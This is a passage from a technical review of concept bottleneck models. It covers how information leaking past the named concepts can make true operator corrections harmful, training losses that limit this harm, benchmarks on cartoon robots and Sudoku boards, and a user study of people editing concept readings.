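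The benefit depends on where the surplus information is. In the animal task with nine concepts, a joint CBM trained with L_int had no unnamed units, so any surplus had to fit into the named values. It was at first more accurate than the independent model, but its accuracy fell as corrections overwrote those values. With a small dataset, unnamed units can also memorise the training pictures. To prevent this on SUN, which has 717 kinds of scene and about 20 training pictures of each, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off a random 75% of the unnamed units during training.

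These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. But they concern average accuracy, which can improve even when some correct corrections make the output worse.

### How a true correction can do harm

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the change in a model's expected error after somebody sets some concepts to their true values:

η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

S is the set of corrected concepts, R_S is the expected error after those corrections, and R_∅ is the expected error before any. The unnamed units keep their old values. A positive η(S) means that the corrections did harm. Verghese and colleagues call this endpoint harm if S contains every named concept and partial harm if it contains only some.

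According to their theorem, the two conditions do not limit this harm. For every ε > 0 and M > 0, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency falls short by less than ε, and η exceeds M.

The proof builds such a case, which an invented driving example can illustrate. A system recommends how much a car should slow down. The right amount is 5 km/h for a wet road and 50 km/h for workers on the road, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The list of named concepts includes "wet road" but not the workers. The concept detector is wrong about whether the road is wet in 1% of images.

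The model has one unnamed unit, z, which indirectly encodes whether there are workers. It is 1 if the detector's wet-road value differs from the true answer to "are there workers?", and 0 if the two match. The label predictor recovers the true answer by comparing the wet-road value with z, since they differ only when there are workers. This works in every image, even when the detector is wrong, because the predictor uses the same wet-road value that was used to compute z.

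The next table follows an image of a wet road with workers on it, for which the right answer is 55 km/h.

| Case | "Wet road" value | z | Workers inferred? | Recommended slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1 | 0 | yes | 55 km/h |
| Detector wrong | 0 | 1 | yes | 50 km/h |
| Detector wrong, operator enters 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 5 km/h |

After the operator enters correct information about the road, the system no longer registers the workers, and its error grows from 5 km/h to 50 km/h.

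Both conditions nevertheless appear to be met almost perfectly. The true wet-road value gives 1 bit of information about the recommended slowing, and the detector's value also gives 1 bit once z is known, so localisation is exact. The true wet-road value leaves 1 bit unknown, which is whether there are workers, and z supplies all of it except 0.08 bits, the entropy of an event with a probability of 1%.

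The average squared error rises from 0.25 to 25. In general, if the detector errs with probability p and the workers matter b times as much as the wet road, the error rises from p to b²p, in squared units of the wet-road effect. A small p can bring sufficiency arbitrarily close to perfect, but a large enough b can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already warned that no property of the concept layer alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the label predictor matters too. The theorem is stronger, since it shows that no label predictor could use this z accurately both before and after corrections. After the correction, the label predictor receives the true wet-road value and z, but these inputs don't indicate whether z was computed from that value or from the opposite one.

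The harm from corrections depends on whether we count errors or measure their size. In the example, the output is wrong for the same 1% of images before and after correction, but the errors are larger after it. With hard concepts and a decision that is either right or wrong, corrections cannot raise the error rate by more than the share of images with a misread concept, because they don't change the output for other images. This limit does not apply to soft scores, as the reversed roadwork decision in the two-sign example showed.

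In this construction, a model that minimised L_int completely would make no errors after the correction. If z simply stored the presence of workers, sufficiency would be exact and the correction would do no harm. But real training only gets close to the minimum, and nearly perfect sufficiency does not prevent the correction from doing harm here.

### Harm partway through the corrections

L_int evaluates a single state, the one in which every concept is correct. An operator with 50 concepts on a screen will probably correct two or three. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss for the steps in between, called L_mono because it rewards errors that fall steadily:

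L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))].

ℓ(S) is the label error for one image after the concepts in S have been corrected, and i is the next concept to correct. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.60 after two corrections. If the third lowers this to 0.50, the penalty is ln(0.60/0.50), or about 0.18. If the third correction leaves the probability unchanged or raises it, the penalty is zero.

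A list of 50 concepts has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, so the program only samples them. For each batch of training images, it draws five correction steps. For each step, it picks how many concepts are already corrected, with every number from none to all but one equally likely, then randomly picks those concepts and the next one to correct. This gives the first correction as much weight in training as the last.

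The penalty L_mono adjusts the unnamed units and the label predictor but cannot directly alter the concept predictions used in the comparison. Without this restriction, the network could lower the penalty by distorting the concept predictions the operator sees. In tests on simulated data, the restriction limited the rise in concept error.

For the bird test, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the 312 original attributes and trained three models on each list, all with 32 unnamed units. They took the true values from the annotations of single photographs and applied the corrections in 512 random orders. Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label error by 0.0198. With L_int, correcting all 50 lowered it by 0.0019, but most sequences of corrections still raised the error at some point.

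| Measure | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of the largest partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Species identified before correction | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Average squared concept error | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The model with neither loss identified 77.9% of the birds, so the protection did not reduce accuracy. That model's concept error was lower, at 0.141, which means L_int made the displayed concepts somewhat less reliable and L_mono partly reversed this.

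The 91.2% figure can include sequences with very little harm, because Verghese and colleagues count a sequence as harmful if any of its 49 intermediate states raises the average label error by more than 0.00000001. The label error is −ln of the probability given to the right species, so a harm of 0.0054 corresponds to a fall in that probability from, say, 0.700 to 0.696. Some of the measured harm may come from annotation mistakes rather than leakage.

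However, each harm figure is an average over 2,374 test photographs. Even when that average is tiny, a true correction could have turned a right answer into a wrong one for a few birds. The share of right decisions that a correction overturns would be more useful to an operator, who corrects one image at a time.

Verghese and colleagues used a smaller, simulated task with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 missing ones, which let them check all 120 orders of correcting the named concepts. Without either extra loss, 84% of these orders passed through a harmful state. Adding L_mono to L_int cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at preventing harm after all five corrections, so the two losses serve different purposes.

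Endpoint harm in the simulated task grew with the importance of the missing concepts. In the bird task, concept lists that explained less about the species were likewise associated with more harm of both kinds. This is a problem for the defence of leakage, because corrections are riskiest with the incomplete lists that made leakage seem necessary.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that a correction can create a combination of values that did not occur in the label predictor's training data, because the named value changes and the unnamed ones do not. One remedy is to update the unnamed values too. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the raw scores of named and unnamed units as jointly normally distributed and estimates for each image how they vary together. If an operator raises one concept's score, the model shifts the unnamed scores by the amount this relationship predicts.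 On the 22-concept bird task, a version with 20 unnamed units identified 68.2% of the birds before correction and over 90% once all 22 concepts were correct. The update does little if the model has learned only a weak relationship, which can happen, according to the paper.

These tests also correct concepts in random order, whereas a real operator would start with those that look wrong or seem important. Verghese and colleagues name this as a limitation, and they name a second one, which is that random corrections can produce combinations of concepts that no real bird would show.

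### Leakage in noisy images

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may raise safety concerns but leaves them out of the defence, arguing that learned shortcuts affect all neural networks. This is a large gap for a camera that works in rain and dusk. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that corrections can stop working properly when images differ from the training data.

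Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white speckles to the test photographs and corrected the concepts in random order. With every concept corrected, an ordinary CBM with one value per concept was as accurate on the noisy images as on the clean ones, because its label predictor received the same values in both cases. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate on the noisy images. Its vectors still contained information from the picture after the corrections, and the noise had distorted that information. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

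The proposed remedy, MixCEM, represents a concept with a fixed vector plus a part that depends on the image. The model multiplies the image-dependent part by 1 − H(p̂), where p̂ is the predicted probability of the concept and H is the entropy in bits. At p̂ = 0.5 the entropy is 1 bit, so the image-dependent part disappears. At p̂ = 0.95 about 71% of it remains. Training also penalizes label errors the model makes when it uses only the fixed vectors and true concepts, and this penalty is a forerunner of L_int.

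After corrections on noisy images, MixCEM was more accurate than the other leaky designs, beating a concept embedding model by up to about 48% on the nine-concept animal task. It did not always recover the accuracy it had on clean images. It also relies on the detector's predictions having low confidence when an image is unusual. If the detector makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, most of the distorted information still gets through.

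### What the operator can conclude from the concepts

The similar top-five weights suggest that the leaky bird model uses its named concepts much as a leak-free model does, but they do not show how much of a given decision came from the unnamed units. A unit contributes its weight times its value, and the values of unnamed units have no fixed scale. If a developer multiplied all those values by ten and divided their weights by ten, the unnamed units would rank lower by weight without changing any prediction.

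Many small contributions can also outweigh a few large ones. If five named concepts each add 2 points to a species' score and 500 unnamed units each add 0.05, the unnamed units supply 25 of the 35 points, even though the top five weights may all belong to named concepts.

The accuracy figures give a better idea of the unnamed units' influence. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds and the independent model 47.6%, so only the leaky model was right on at least 25.7% of them. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, so the unnamed units probably account for most of these cases.

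*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* points out that a model can respond well to corrections and still keep much of its information about the label in the side channel. In one example, a linear model predicted from portraits whether a person was young, and many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed units. The largest weights moved to named concepts, such as grey hair, when training penalized predictions that change when the side channel is turned off. Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

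Havasi and colleagues propose switching off the side channel for a single image, which lets an operator check whether the decision about that image depended on the channel. L_int and L_mono don't provide this information because they measure errors after corrections, not the source of the original prediction.

However, removing the side channel does not make a system safe. A strict model can explain its mistakes clearly and still misidentify more than half the birds. When a well-calibrated strict model cannot tell the two signs apart, it can at least assign each a probability of 50%, and the car can alert the driver. This works if such pairs are rare, but not if half the signs on a road need the driver's attention.

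Espinosa Zarlenga answers the remaining doubts by arguing that partial explanations are useful. Experts also explain their judgements only in part, and a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot explain everything either. On this view, an operator who chooses the leak-free model gives up accuracy for no benefit.

The concepts of a strictly leak-free model fully explain its output, even though they cannot fully explain the true label. An engineer investigating why a car failed to alert its driver needs an explanation of the output, and a side channel makes the concepts' explanation incomplete. A partial explanation can still help if the operator knows which part is missing. For example, the named concepts may show why the system recognised a triangular warning sign, while an unnamed unit led it to classify the sign as roadwork. If the screen shows only the concepts, the operator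 is likely to mistake them for the full explanation.

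## Does correcting a concept correct the decision?

Whether correcting a concept improves the decision depends on the concept list, the training labels, the model's design and the person making the correction. Ordinary datasets rarely let researchers change one of these while holding the others fixed, so in *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues built two artificial tasks. Because they wrote the rule that connects the concepts to the label, they know what each correction should do.

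### Robots with a known rule

The first task is to sort small pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Eight features determine the type through a score, in which each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5.

The probability that a robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score). A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp (99.8%). If it also had knees, its score would be −1.5 and it would almost certainly be a Drent.

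The concept list omits elbows, so someone who knew the seven listed concepts perfectly could classify only about 93% of the robots correctly, compared with 99% for someone who knew all eight features. An ordinary network reaches 88% from the pixels. The CBM starts at 84.5%, partly because its detector does no better than chance on knees, which it cannot make out in pictures 32 pixels wide.

A program then replaced predicted concepts with their true values, but only for robots where this had more than a 20% chance of changing the predicted type. The table shows the CBM's accuracy over all robots.

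| Concept list | No corrections | Up to 1 per robot | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven right concepts | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Only the foot shapes seen in training | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

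With the right concepts, one correction per robot was enough to lift the CBM well above the ordinary network.

The second row shows the results when annotators list only what they have seen. The training pictures contain six of the ten foot shapes, so the list replaces "pointy feet" with six narrower concepts such as "flat square feet". Of the test robots, 40% have one of the other four shapes. All six foot concepts are correctly "absent" for these robots, so the label predictor cannot determine whether their feet are pointy. After full correction, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy was still about two percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.

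Leaky designs did not solve this problem. The concept embedding model's vectors contained the missing foot shape: a classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could identify it with at least 99% accuracy. But a classifier trained only on familiar feet had an accuracy between 30% and 90%, depending on the training run. The label predictor, also trained only on familiar feet, made little use of the information.

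Skirzyński and colleagues also tried a rule under which 87.5% of the robots are Glorps. The probabilistic CBM had the highest accuracy before correction, 87.5%, because it classified every robot as a Glorp. Correcting one concept per robot left its accuracy unchanged, while the ordinary CBM rose from 83.9% to 95.2%. The probabilistic model replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", and it trains those vectors to match its detector. If the detector cannot recognise the concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical, so the operator's choice between them has little effect. This would be a serious fault in a system for detecting rare hazards, and the accuracy figure would not reveal it.

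### Correcting a model with its own answers

In the last three rows of the table, entering true concept values makes the model worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections on the same robots and concepts, but entered the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. If the detector gave "antennae" 0.7, the program entered "present". Rounding adds no information, so the output should not change if the model uses only the yes-or-no content of its concepts.

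The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the corrected robots alone, averaged over the three correction budgets.

| Concept list | CBM, own answers | CBM, true values | Embedding model, own answers | Embedding model, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven right concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Only the foot shapes seen in training | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
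| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

The lists in the last three rows use a label-free CBM that passes on concept scores. A correction replaces a concept's score with the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores, which erases any other information the score contained. Accuracy fell about as much when corrections used the model's own answers as when they used the true ones, so overwriting the scores caused most of the drop. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage.

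The same test would detect the leaky red-border score in the two-sign example, where entering "present" for a roadwork sign changes the decision to "yield". The test needs no concept labels, and it needs no task labels either if the developer only counts changed outputs. A system could also run it on single images while in use and flag any decision that changes.

However, a fall in accuracy does not prove a fault. The embedding model lost 16.4 points with the right concepts, even though true corrections helped it a great deal in that setting. A likely reason is that when a detector cannot see the knees, it gives a probability near 0.5, and rounding turns that uncertainty into a guess. The ordinary CBM does not lose information this way because its label predictor works with yes-or-no values from the start.

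Passing the test is also weak evidence. A model with a side channel passes easily, because entering its own answers doesn't change the unnamed units. Hard models pass by construction, even if their label predictor exploits patterns in the detector's mistakes. The second half of the experiment is therefore just as important. Entering the true values should improve the decision more than entering the model's own answers does.

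The pattern also appeared in two datasets of real images. Derm7pt contains 2,022 close-up photographs of skin lesions, with seven concepts marked by clinicians. The other is a subset of the bird photographs that covers 25 species and keeps the original annotations of individual pictures.

| Model | Before | One correction | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians' concepts | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
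| Skin lesions, label-free | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds, annotators' concepts | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, label-free | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

The bird results come from a single training run. Even so, a buyer who compared the two bird models before correction would choose the one whose performance drops sharply when its concepts are corrected.

### Errors by the person who corrects

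The corrections discussed so far were all accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested imperfect corrections from a simulated expert, who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered from a larger image of the robot and was right about 80% of the time overall. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain that perfect corrections bring, but the language model's recovered only 11%.

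The difference comes almost entirely from the knees, the concept that most often needs correcting. The expert was right about them 80% of the time and the language model 50%. Swapping their answers on this concept alone also swapped their results, as the table shows for the seven right concepts.

| Who answers | Up to 1 per robot | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
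| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |

The language model was small and is now old, and a current model might well detect the knees. But a corrector would still add value only where the detector is weak. If both do poorly on the same concepts, which is likely when they receive the same blurred image, a high average score for the corrector is little evidence that it helps.

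The expert's row also shows that accuracy fell as the expert made more corrections. The first correction usually replaced a chance-level reading with an answer that was right 80% of the time. Later corrections presumably replaced readings that were already more than 80% accurate.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this comparison into a training objective. For each concept, the model can either answer or ask a person. A wrong answer of its own costs 1. Asking costs a fixed amount λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. Asking therefore pays only if

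chance that the model is wrong > chance that the person is wrong + λ.

With λ = 0.1, the robot model should defer to the expert on knees, since 0.5 is more than 0.2 + 0.1. It should not defer on any concept that it detects with more than 70% accuracy.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the idea on the bird photographs, simulating human answers from how sure the original annotators had been. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model passed five of the 112 concepts to the simulated human. Most were hard to see, such as underparts hidden by grass, and some of the answers were wrong. Over the whole test set, a model that could pass concepts to a human did no better than one that could pass only the final label. But the simulated humans always knew the species, which favours passing them the label.

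*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found, using photographs of birds, animals and faces, that the model designs that gained most from true corrections also lost most from false ones. In a text-grading system described in *REC-CBM* (2026), deliberately wrong values for four concepts cut accuracy from 70% to 27.5%, and random values cut it to 37.5%.

Mistakes in the training labels limit what even a perfect corrector can achieve. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the concept labels for the bird photographs, trained a CBM on the altered labels, and corrected every concept at test time.

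| Share of training labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with every concept corrected | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 53.1% |

At 40% label noise, the model with every concept corrected was still less accurate than the model trained on clean labels was without corrections (74.3%). The label predictor had learned the wrong weights, and correcting the concepts does not change them. For example, the weight on "grey back" for Le Conte's sparrow had shrunk to almost zero. Park and colleagues also found that a few wrong corrections reduced accuracy only slightly in a model trained on clean labels, but much more in one trained on noisy labels. Real annotators do not make errors at random, so the exact percentages will differ elsewhere.

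Correcting concepts can also make right decisions wrong, even when average accuracy rises. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the researchers moderately raised the scores of the concepts that each image's labels marked as present. Accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The change fixed 60.7% of the wrong answers but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong, which is about 14 decisions fixed and 8 spoiled per 100 photographs. The ratio was better on ImageNet, with about 7.5 fixed and 2.2 spoiled per 100. When the researchers shuffled the concept labels, accuracy on birds dropped to 53.5%, so the benefit depended on raising the right concepts. An operator who corrects concepts when the decision is already right therefore risks making it wrong, even with true information.

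### A sensible edit that removes the benefit

An engineer who audits the label predictor's weights may want to constrain some of them before training. In a medical system, for instance, a symptom of a disease should never lower the predicted risk. Skirzyński and colleagues tested such a constraint on the robots by forbidding a negative weight for knees. The true weight is negative, so the trained weight was zero. An engineer could easily impose this mistaken constraint, because both types of robot can have knees and the detector cannot recognise them.

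The edit would pass the usual checks. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and the constrained model was more accurate than the original on test pictures because it now ignored a reading that was pure noise. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original, which ended up more accurate. The edit had removed the one input through which a person could add information. A team that plans to have people correct the system should therefore repeat the correction tests after every change to the weights.

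### How much work can a system take over at 99% accuracy?

The second benchmark is about a system that handles routine cases alone and passes doubtful ones to a person. The task is to decide whether a completed Sudoku is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A concept is true if its row, column or block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. The boards mix printed digits with handwriting and small pencil marks.

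The model gives each board a probability of being valid and abstains if that probability falls in a middle band. Skirzyński and colleagues set the band's width so that the model's decisions are 99% accurate on validation boards. When the model abstains, a person checks one concept at a time until the probability leaves the band or the budget runs out. The work saved is the share of boards the model decides minus the average share of concepts a person checks. If a model decides 84% of boards and people check 2% of all concepts, it saves 82% of the work.

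| Model and image quality | No checks | Up to 1 per deferred board | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, sharp image | 79.8% | 81.0% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| Embedding model, sharp image | 72.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary network, sharp image | 2.6% | – | – | – |
| CBM, coarse image | 58.8% | 63.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Embedding model, coarse image | 36.4% | 38.3% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary network, coarse image | 4.3% | – | – | – |

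The ordinary network was rarely confident enough to decide. It had to learn the whole rule from 600 training boards, while the CBM learned the 27 conditions separately, so this comparison favours concepts more than most tasks would.

With the CBM on sharp images, having people check everything saved less work than having them check nothing. This happened because the label predictor adds up weighted concepts, so it treats a board with two broken conditions as nearly valid, with an average probability of 0.89. About 42% of the boards the CBM had deferred would have stayed in the middle band even with all 27 concepts correct. Since the rule is known here, a developer could program it in. Skirzyński and colleagues did so in a separate test with wrong labels in the training data, and the wrong labels then had no effect. With 30% of the labels flipped, a CBM with a learned label predictor lost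 about 5 points of accuracy, and an ordinary network lost about 20.

Small errors in individual concepts add up. On the coarse images, the detectors' accuracy per concept fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. A perception system that needs many conditions to hold at once would have the same problem.

The amount of work saved also depends on the accuracy target. At a target of 95%, the CBM saved 94.8% of the work on sharp images without any checks, 15 points more than at 99%. A model that meets the 99% target in validation could still miss it on new boards, because each threshold was set using only 200 validation boards. If a model decides 160 of them without an error, its true error rate could still be almost 2%.

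### Corrections in unfamiliar conditions

People are most likely to step in when conditions are unusual, which is also when leakage poisoning can spoil their corrections. For such cases, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard, bounded intervenability. For any set S of corrected concepts with true values c_S, and under any test conditions, a model should satisfy

E[P_model(y | x, c_S)] ≥ E[P(y | c_S)].

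The left side is the average probability that the corrected model gives the right label. The right side is what the best possible predictor would achieve from the corrected concepts alone. The system should never do worse than someone who ignores the camera and reasons only from what the operator entered. To estimate the right side, the researchers trained a network to predict the label from any subset of the true concepts.

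The test photographs had black and white speckles in up to 10% of their values. Among the designs that let extra information through, only MixCEM, which reduces that information when a concept is uncertain, usually met the standard. It failed on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of celebrity portraits, both of which have unreliable concept labels. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, after corrections, MixCEM outperformed even a version of the concept embedding model trained to respond to corrections, by up to about 41%.

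Some of this comes from how MixCEM is trained. For each image, training randomly replaces a quarter of the predicted concepts with their true values and drops some of the image-dependent parts, so the label predictor learns to work without those parts. In use, the model averages 50 predictions, each with different parts missing.

The model is still not robust without an operator's corrections. On the bird task with 22 concepts, MixCEM and the concept embedding model each identified the species correctly in about 74% of clean photographs. Corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Because correction starts from such low accuracy, an operator would have to correct nearly every image.

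Speckles are also a mild substitute for rain or dusk. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw similar improvements with blurred, distorted and low-resolution images and with changed backgrounds. On Koh and colleagues' background test, with all 22 concepts corrected, MixCEM's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than that of the version trained to respond to corrections. However, with the full list of concepts and no corrections, the probabilistic CBM did better than MixCEM.

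Whether correcting concepts corrects the decision also depends on the label predictor. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports that, on images that were half noise, some models did not recover even when given every true concept. Models recovered if their label predictor had the same form as the true rule, such as a formula instead of a flexible network that also uses the image.

In all these tests, a program took the true values from the annotations, so the noise never affected the corrections. This setup is generous, because a person looking at the same degraded picture may not be able to tell whether the symbol is there. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that MixCEM may not block the distorted information in this case. Corrections can help in fog only if the operator has a better view than the camera or another source of information.

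### Spreading one correction to related concepts

Correcting concepts one at a time is slow, and several are often wrong at once. If dusk makes a sign look grey, the detector may miss both "white" and "red border". Koh and colleagues dealt with this by correcting concepts in fixed groups. Newer models learn from data which other concepts to change when one is corrected.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues update the other named concepts in the same way as the unnamed units, using the covariance of each pair of scores. The covariance measures how far two scores tend to err in the same direction. When an operator corrects concept i, another concept j moves to

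new score j = old score j + (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (entered score i − old score i).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the raw scores are −0.5 for "white" and −0.4 for "red border", each with a variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.8. The operator marks "white" as present, and the model sets its score to 3.0, based on the 95th percentile in the training data. The score for "red border" then rises by 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 to 2.4, and its probability goes from 0.40 to 0.92, so correcting "white" also corrects "red border".

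This step can also introduce an error. If the sign has a blue border, the step produces a red border that nobody entered. A false correction spreads in the same way. The display should therefore mark the values the system changed itself so the operator can check them.

Tests showed both effects. On birds, corrections that spread to other concepts made the concept readings more accurate than those of a concept embedding model. On animals, the readings at first became slightly less accurate overall and recovered only as the corrections continued. In the bird task with 22 concepts, the spreading model also identified more species than the embedding model after just a few corrections, when an operator needs the help most. The two models differ in other ways, so spreading may not explain the whole advantage. The number of covariances grows with the square of the number of concepts, so long lists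 require much more computation.

Other models spread corrections in different ways. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific, so lowering one concept's score also affects related concepts. Corrections in this model repaired 19% more wrong predictions than the same corrections in a label-free CBM. The test included only images the model had misclassified, so it does not show how many correct predictions such corrections would spoil. Energy-based CBMs link the image, the concepts and the label in a single scoring function. In the robot task with the seven right concepts, one true correction lowered such a model's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%, because the model predicts from the image until someone corrects a concept, then predicts from the concepts.

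### Which concepts to check when there is time for only a few

In the robot task, the first correction brought nearly all of the possible gain because the program chose which concept to check by its responsiveness, the probability that checking it would change the decision. To calculate this for one concept, the program adds up the detector's probabilities for whichever answers, "present" or "absent", would lead to a different output.

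In the invented example of the dirty roadwork sign, the detector gives the construction-site symbol a probability of 0.31, and the hard model outputs "no roadwork". If a check shows that the symbol is present, the output changes, so the symbol's responsiveness is 0.31. The red border has a probability of 0.90, but its responsiveness is zero because the output is the same whether or not the border is present. An operator with time for one check should look at the symbol.

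Simpler rules use only part of this information. Park and colleagues recommend starting with the concepts the detector is least sure about, which also tend to be those most damaged by noisy training labels. But an uncertain concept may have no influence on the decision. Starting with the most heavily weighted concepts may not help either, because the detector may already have read them correctly. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that ranking concepts by both their weight and their current value repaired wrong decisions with fewer corrections than ranking by weight alone. However, that test stopped as soon as the label was right, and a real operator can't know when that happens.

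Some models need many corrections, regardless of the order in which they are made. Galliamov and colleagues report that hard CBMs eventually reached high accuracy on the animal photographs but improved slowly over the first few corrections. Developers should therefore measure the gain after the number of checks an operator will have time for, rather than after every concept has been corrected. Verghese and colleagues propose training models against harm from partial corrections, which serves the same purpose.

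Responsiveness also doesn't measure how well the operator can judge each concept. The robot results suggest comparing the operator's accuracy with the detector's for each concept, on images from the conditions the system will meet, and asking the operator only about concepts they judge clearly better. If neither can read a concept, that is a reason to get a better image or to stop, since the operator's guess would be no better than the detector's.

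Finally, every rule that relies on the detector's own probabilities misses the detector's confident errors. If dirt on the sign made the detector give the symbol a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.31, the symbol's responsiveness would be 0.02, far below the threshold of 0.2, and the system would never prompt the operator to check it. These errors are the most dangerous, and operators will find them only if they also check some images at random.

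## Do people decide better when they can see and change the concepts?

In almost all correction experiments so far, a program entered the true concept values. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied how people use the concepts, with 705 participants making 6,959 decisions.

### Emails and sparrows

In the first task, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each task had its own CBM with six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for the emails and "striped chest" and "white throat" for the birds.

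Bogani and colleagues chose tasks that differ in how familiar they are and how objective their concepts are. Most people have some idea of what a fraudulent email looks like, but whether it has an "operational tone" is partly a matter of opinion. Few people can tell the two sparrows apart, but a striped chest is easy to see. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the bird labels.

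Participants were in one of four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw six boxes, coloured blue for concepts the model had detected and grey for the rest. The fourth could also click on the boxes to change them and watch the label update. Everyone judged ten items and got no feedback on their answers. The model was right on eight of the ten items, so a person who always followed it would have scored 80%.

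| Support | Emails, all | Emails, model wrong | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | about 66% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 55% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 68% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | about 63% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's other results and could be off by up to five points.

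In both tasks, people who saw the concepts were more accurate than people without help. They were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label, whether or not they could edit the concepts. They were only two or three points more accurate than the model.

The items the model got wrong matter most for oversight, because that is when an operator is needed. On the sparrows, people without help did best on these items, and seeing the model's label seems to have led others to repeat its mistakes, which is called over-reliance. The differences are not statistically significant, partly because each person saw only two such items.

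On the emails, people who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them resisted wrong labels more often than people who saw only the label (68% against 55%, p = 0.047). This is the clearest sign in either task that seeing concepts protects people from a model's errors. But people without help did about as well, so the concepts seem only to have offset the harm of showing the label.

### Who changed the concepts?

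People who could edit the concept readings were more likely to change wrong ones than correct ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. They changed 33% of the wrong readings and 5% of the correct ones in the sparrow task, and 22% and 9% in the email task. About a third of the people in each task never changed a concept. Even those who did left roughly half of the wrong sparrow readings unchanged.

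Editing made no clear difference with the emails, where people were right on 82% of the items they edited and 83% of the others. With the sparrows, they were right on 88% of the items they edited and 79% of the others. When Bogani and colleagues left out the 30 people who had never edited a sparrow concept, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%. The improvement over the label-only group's 79% was then only just significant (p = 0.049).

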